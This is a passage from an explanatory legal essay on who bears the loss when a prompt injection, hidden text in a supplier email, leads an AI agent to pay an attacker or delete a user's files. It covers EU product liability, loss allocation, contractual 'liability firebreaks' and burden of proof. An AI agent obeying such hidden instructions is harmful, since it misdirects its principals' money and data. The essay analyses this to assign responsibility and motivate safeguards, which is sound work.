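UNCITRAL leaves the employer's claims against the provider to other law. In practice, the employer would rely mainly on its contract with the provider, and software contracts often cap or exclude liability for such losses.

Some victims in the EU will have a claim that no contract can exclude. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and counts software as a product. A cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive's recitals mention a third party exploiting a vulnerability, which describes a prompt injection well. They also state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a provider couldn't avoid liability by warning in its manual that the agent may obey hidden text.

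A successful injection doesn't prove a defect, however. The test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court might decide that they aren't entitled to expect an agent to resist every attack. The existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect either, so a provider isn't liable merely because 20% of attacks on its agent succeed and only 2% succeed against a competitor's.

The provider also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. That will be difficult to argue for prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. Even if nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely, the defence doesn't cover a defect that someone could have discovered.

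Alice's employer can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. The recitals also exclude pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or damage to property, so a private person whose agent paid an attacker would probably fail. If the hidden text had made the agent delete her family photos, she could claim the cost of restoring them, but she might get nothing if she had a free backup.

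The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the European Union corrected it on 7 May 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, including Alice's agent, since it made the payment on 2 November. An update that substantially changed an older agent could bring it under the new rules.

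### Who should bear the loss

The first reason for making the deployer, here Alice's employer, bear the loss is that the employer chose the agent, decided what it could do, and benefits from its work. Neither the bank nor the printer shop took part in those decisions. Bearing the loss also gives the employer a reason to take inexpensive precautions, such as the list of suppliers' accounts that would have stopped the payment. And if the employer bears the loss, outsiders can deal with the agent without having to work out whether someone has manipulated it. UNCITRAL likewise starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output.

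But the employer can't retrain the model, whereas the provider can improve it for every customer at once. The provider also sees attacks on many customers and can spread the cost of losses through its prices. Gray Swan found large differences between models in its tests, and a provider that had to pay for successful attacks would have a strong reason not to sell a weak model for handling payments. For a related reason, the European Union eases the burden of proof for injured people, who know far less about a product than its manufacturer does.

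However, the provider doesn't decide how each customer uses the agent. One company may let it pay only ten listed suppliers, while another gives it unrestricted access to a bank account. If the provider had to cover both companies' losses and charged them the same price, the careful company would subsidise the careless one. The provider might also forbid payments altogether.

The loss could instead fall on whoever failed to take a specified precaution. The provider would have to keep untrusted text away from sensitive actions, the employer maintain a list of payees, the supplier secure its mailbox, and the bank check the payee's name. Each party would then have a reason to maintain the safeguard it controls. A court could check whether each had done so without understanding the model.

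American courts have reasoned this way about email fraud without AI. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker got into a car dealer's email and sent a buyer false payment instructions. The buyer sent the hacker about $736,000 meant to pay for 20 vehicles. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether either side's carelessness had contributed to the loss and to divide it accordingly. The case closely resembles Alice's invoice, although dividing fault after a trial is much less predictable than agreeing on a list of precautions in advance.

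A rule that lists required precautions has to be updated as attacks change, and it leaves open who bears the loss when everyone has complied. For payments between businesses, it seems best to specify precautions and have the deployer bear any remaining loss, because the deployer sets the limits and can insure itself. Consumers can't evaluate an agent's security or negotiate its terms, so for them it would be better if the provider bore the loss by default.

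Businesses can write such rules into their contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms for this kind of dealing, dated 28 May 2026, which the European Law Institute hasn't approved. The institute adopted separate model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

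### Liability firebreaks

Allocating the loss gets harder when agents from several companies pass work along a chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026 by three researchers at Google DeepMind, starts from the contracts between neighbours in the chain. If A hires B and B hires C, B is liable to A for C's failure and can then claim against C. But the user at the top can't be expected to audit an agent many steps away, and responsibility may be spread across so many parties that nobody answers for the result.

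The paper therefore proposes liability firebreaks, which are points set in advance by contract where an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent that assumes liability in effect insures the user against the failures of later agents. The paper also proposes stricter firebreaks for irreversible acts, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

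Since a program has no assets, the company operating the agent would have to accept the liability. The paper also suggests that agents post a financial stake before they start work that could cover some of the losses.

In Alice's case, liability depends largely on where the firebreak is. Suppose it is at the payment sub-agent, which belongs to an outside payment service. The service then covers failures further down the chain, but the manipulation happened further up, when the main agent read the email. The sub-agent paid the account it was told to pay, so the service would probably owe nothing. If the firebreak were at the main agent, its operator would be liable for the handover and the payment that followed, but the contract would still have to state that "downstream actions" include those that go wrong because the main agent gave bad instructions.

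Whether the operator covers the loss or stops to ask Alice depends on the expected loss. If payments average 2,000 euros and manipulation misdirects one in 100,000, covering the loss costs the operator an average of 2 cents per payment. At one in 1,000, it costs 2 euros, and many operators would rather ask Alice. The firebreak therefore gives operators a reason to use robust models, but it may also produce a lot of approval prompts.

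Another drawback of returning to Alice is that, if she approves a prompt without noticing the false account number, the operator can argue that she authorised the payment and that her employer must bear the loss. The paper itself warns against creating a "moral crumple zone" by putting a person without meaningful control in the chain merely to absorb liability. To avoid this, the contract could shift the loss to the employer only if the prompt showed the account number and flagged it as new. The paper doesn't test firebreaks in practice, so it is unclear whether operators would accept them.

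### When nobody can show manipulation

The answers so far assume that the investigator has proved what happened. If the hidden text is gone, or reruns of the agent give no clear result, the outcome often depends on who has to prove what.

| Claim | Who must prove what | Likely result if the cause stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shop enforces an order under UETA | The shop must show that the order came from the employer or its agent | The employer stays bound |
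| American company seeks a refund from its bank | The bank must show that it followed the security procedure, and the company that the order didn't come through its own people or systems | The company bears the loss |
| EU consumer seeks a refund from her bank | The bank must show authentication, and its own record of it may not be enough to prove consent | The bank is more likely to bear the loss |
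| Customer sues the employer in California over deleted files | The customer must show carelessness and causation, and the employer must support any claim that an attacker was at fault | The employer can blame neither the attacker nor the AI |
| EU consumer sues the provider over deleted photos | The consumer must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but the court may presume some of this | The provider may have to disprove the defect |
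| Employer sues the provider under their contract | The employer must show a breach and the resulting loss | The claim probably fails |

The employer is bound to an honest seller whether or not the agent was manipulated, so proof of manipulation changes very little for the shop's claim. Proof would matter if the employer relied on article 8 of the Model Law. That article doesn't allocate the burden of proof, but national rules would often place it on the party trying to escape the contract.

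Proof matters most to defendants in California. Before Assembly Bill No. 316, an employer that couldn't explain its agent's behaviour might have argued that the AI had acted on its own. Now it needs evidence that someone else was responsible. An employer that kept the original email and an independent record of what the agent read is in a much better position than one with only a payment log.

Under the EU's product liability directive, a court must presume a defect if the provider fails to disclose relevant evidence. According to the recitals, the same applies if the product lacks logging that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the consumer need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, without having to explain how the AI system works. The provider can rebut all these presumptions, which gives it a good reason to keep detailed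 logs.

A consumer may not need to know whether anyone manipulated the agent. Suppose that, on the evidence, there is a 45% chance that hidden text caused the agent to delete her photos, a 45% chance that the model made its own mistake, and a 10% chance that she deleted them herself. If she had to show that manipulation was more likely than not, her claim would fail. But there is a 90% chance that the agent deleted the photos without her wanting it to, so she has a strong case if the court would treat both kinds of failure as defects.

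Alice's employer gets no such help, because the directive doesn't cover its loss. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The employer would therefore need to prove its case against the provider under ordinary national rules, using logs that the provider may control.

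The employer may also suspect Alice of planting the hidden line. It would normally have to prove that too, and a payment made under her token is weak evidence of fraud. When nobody can show whether an attacker, the model or Alice caused the payment, the employer will probably bear the loss, because the money left its account and it lacks the proof to recover the money from anyone else.
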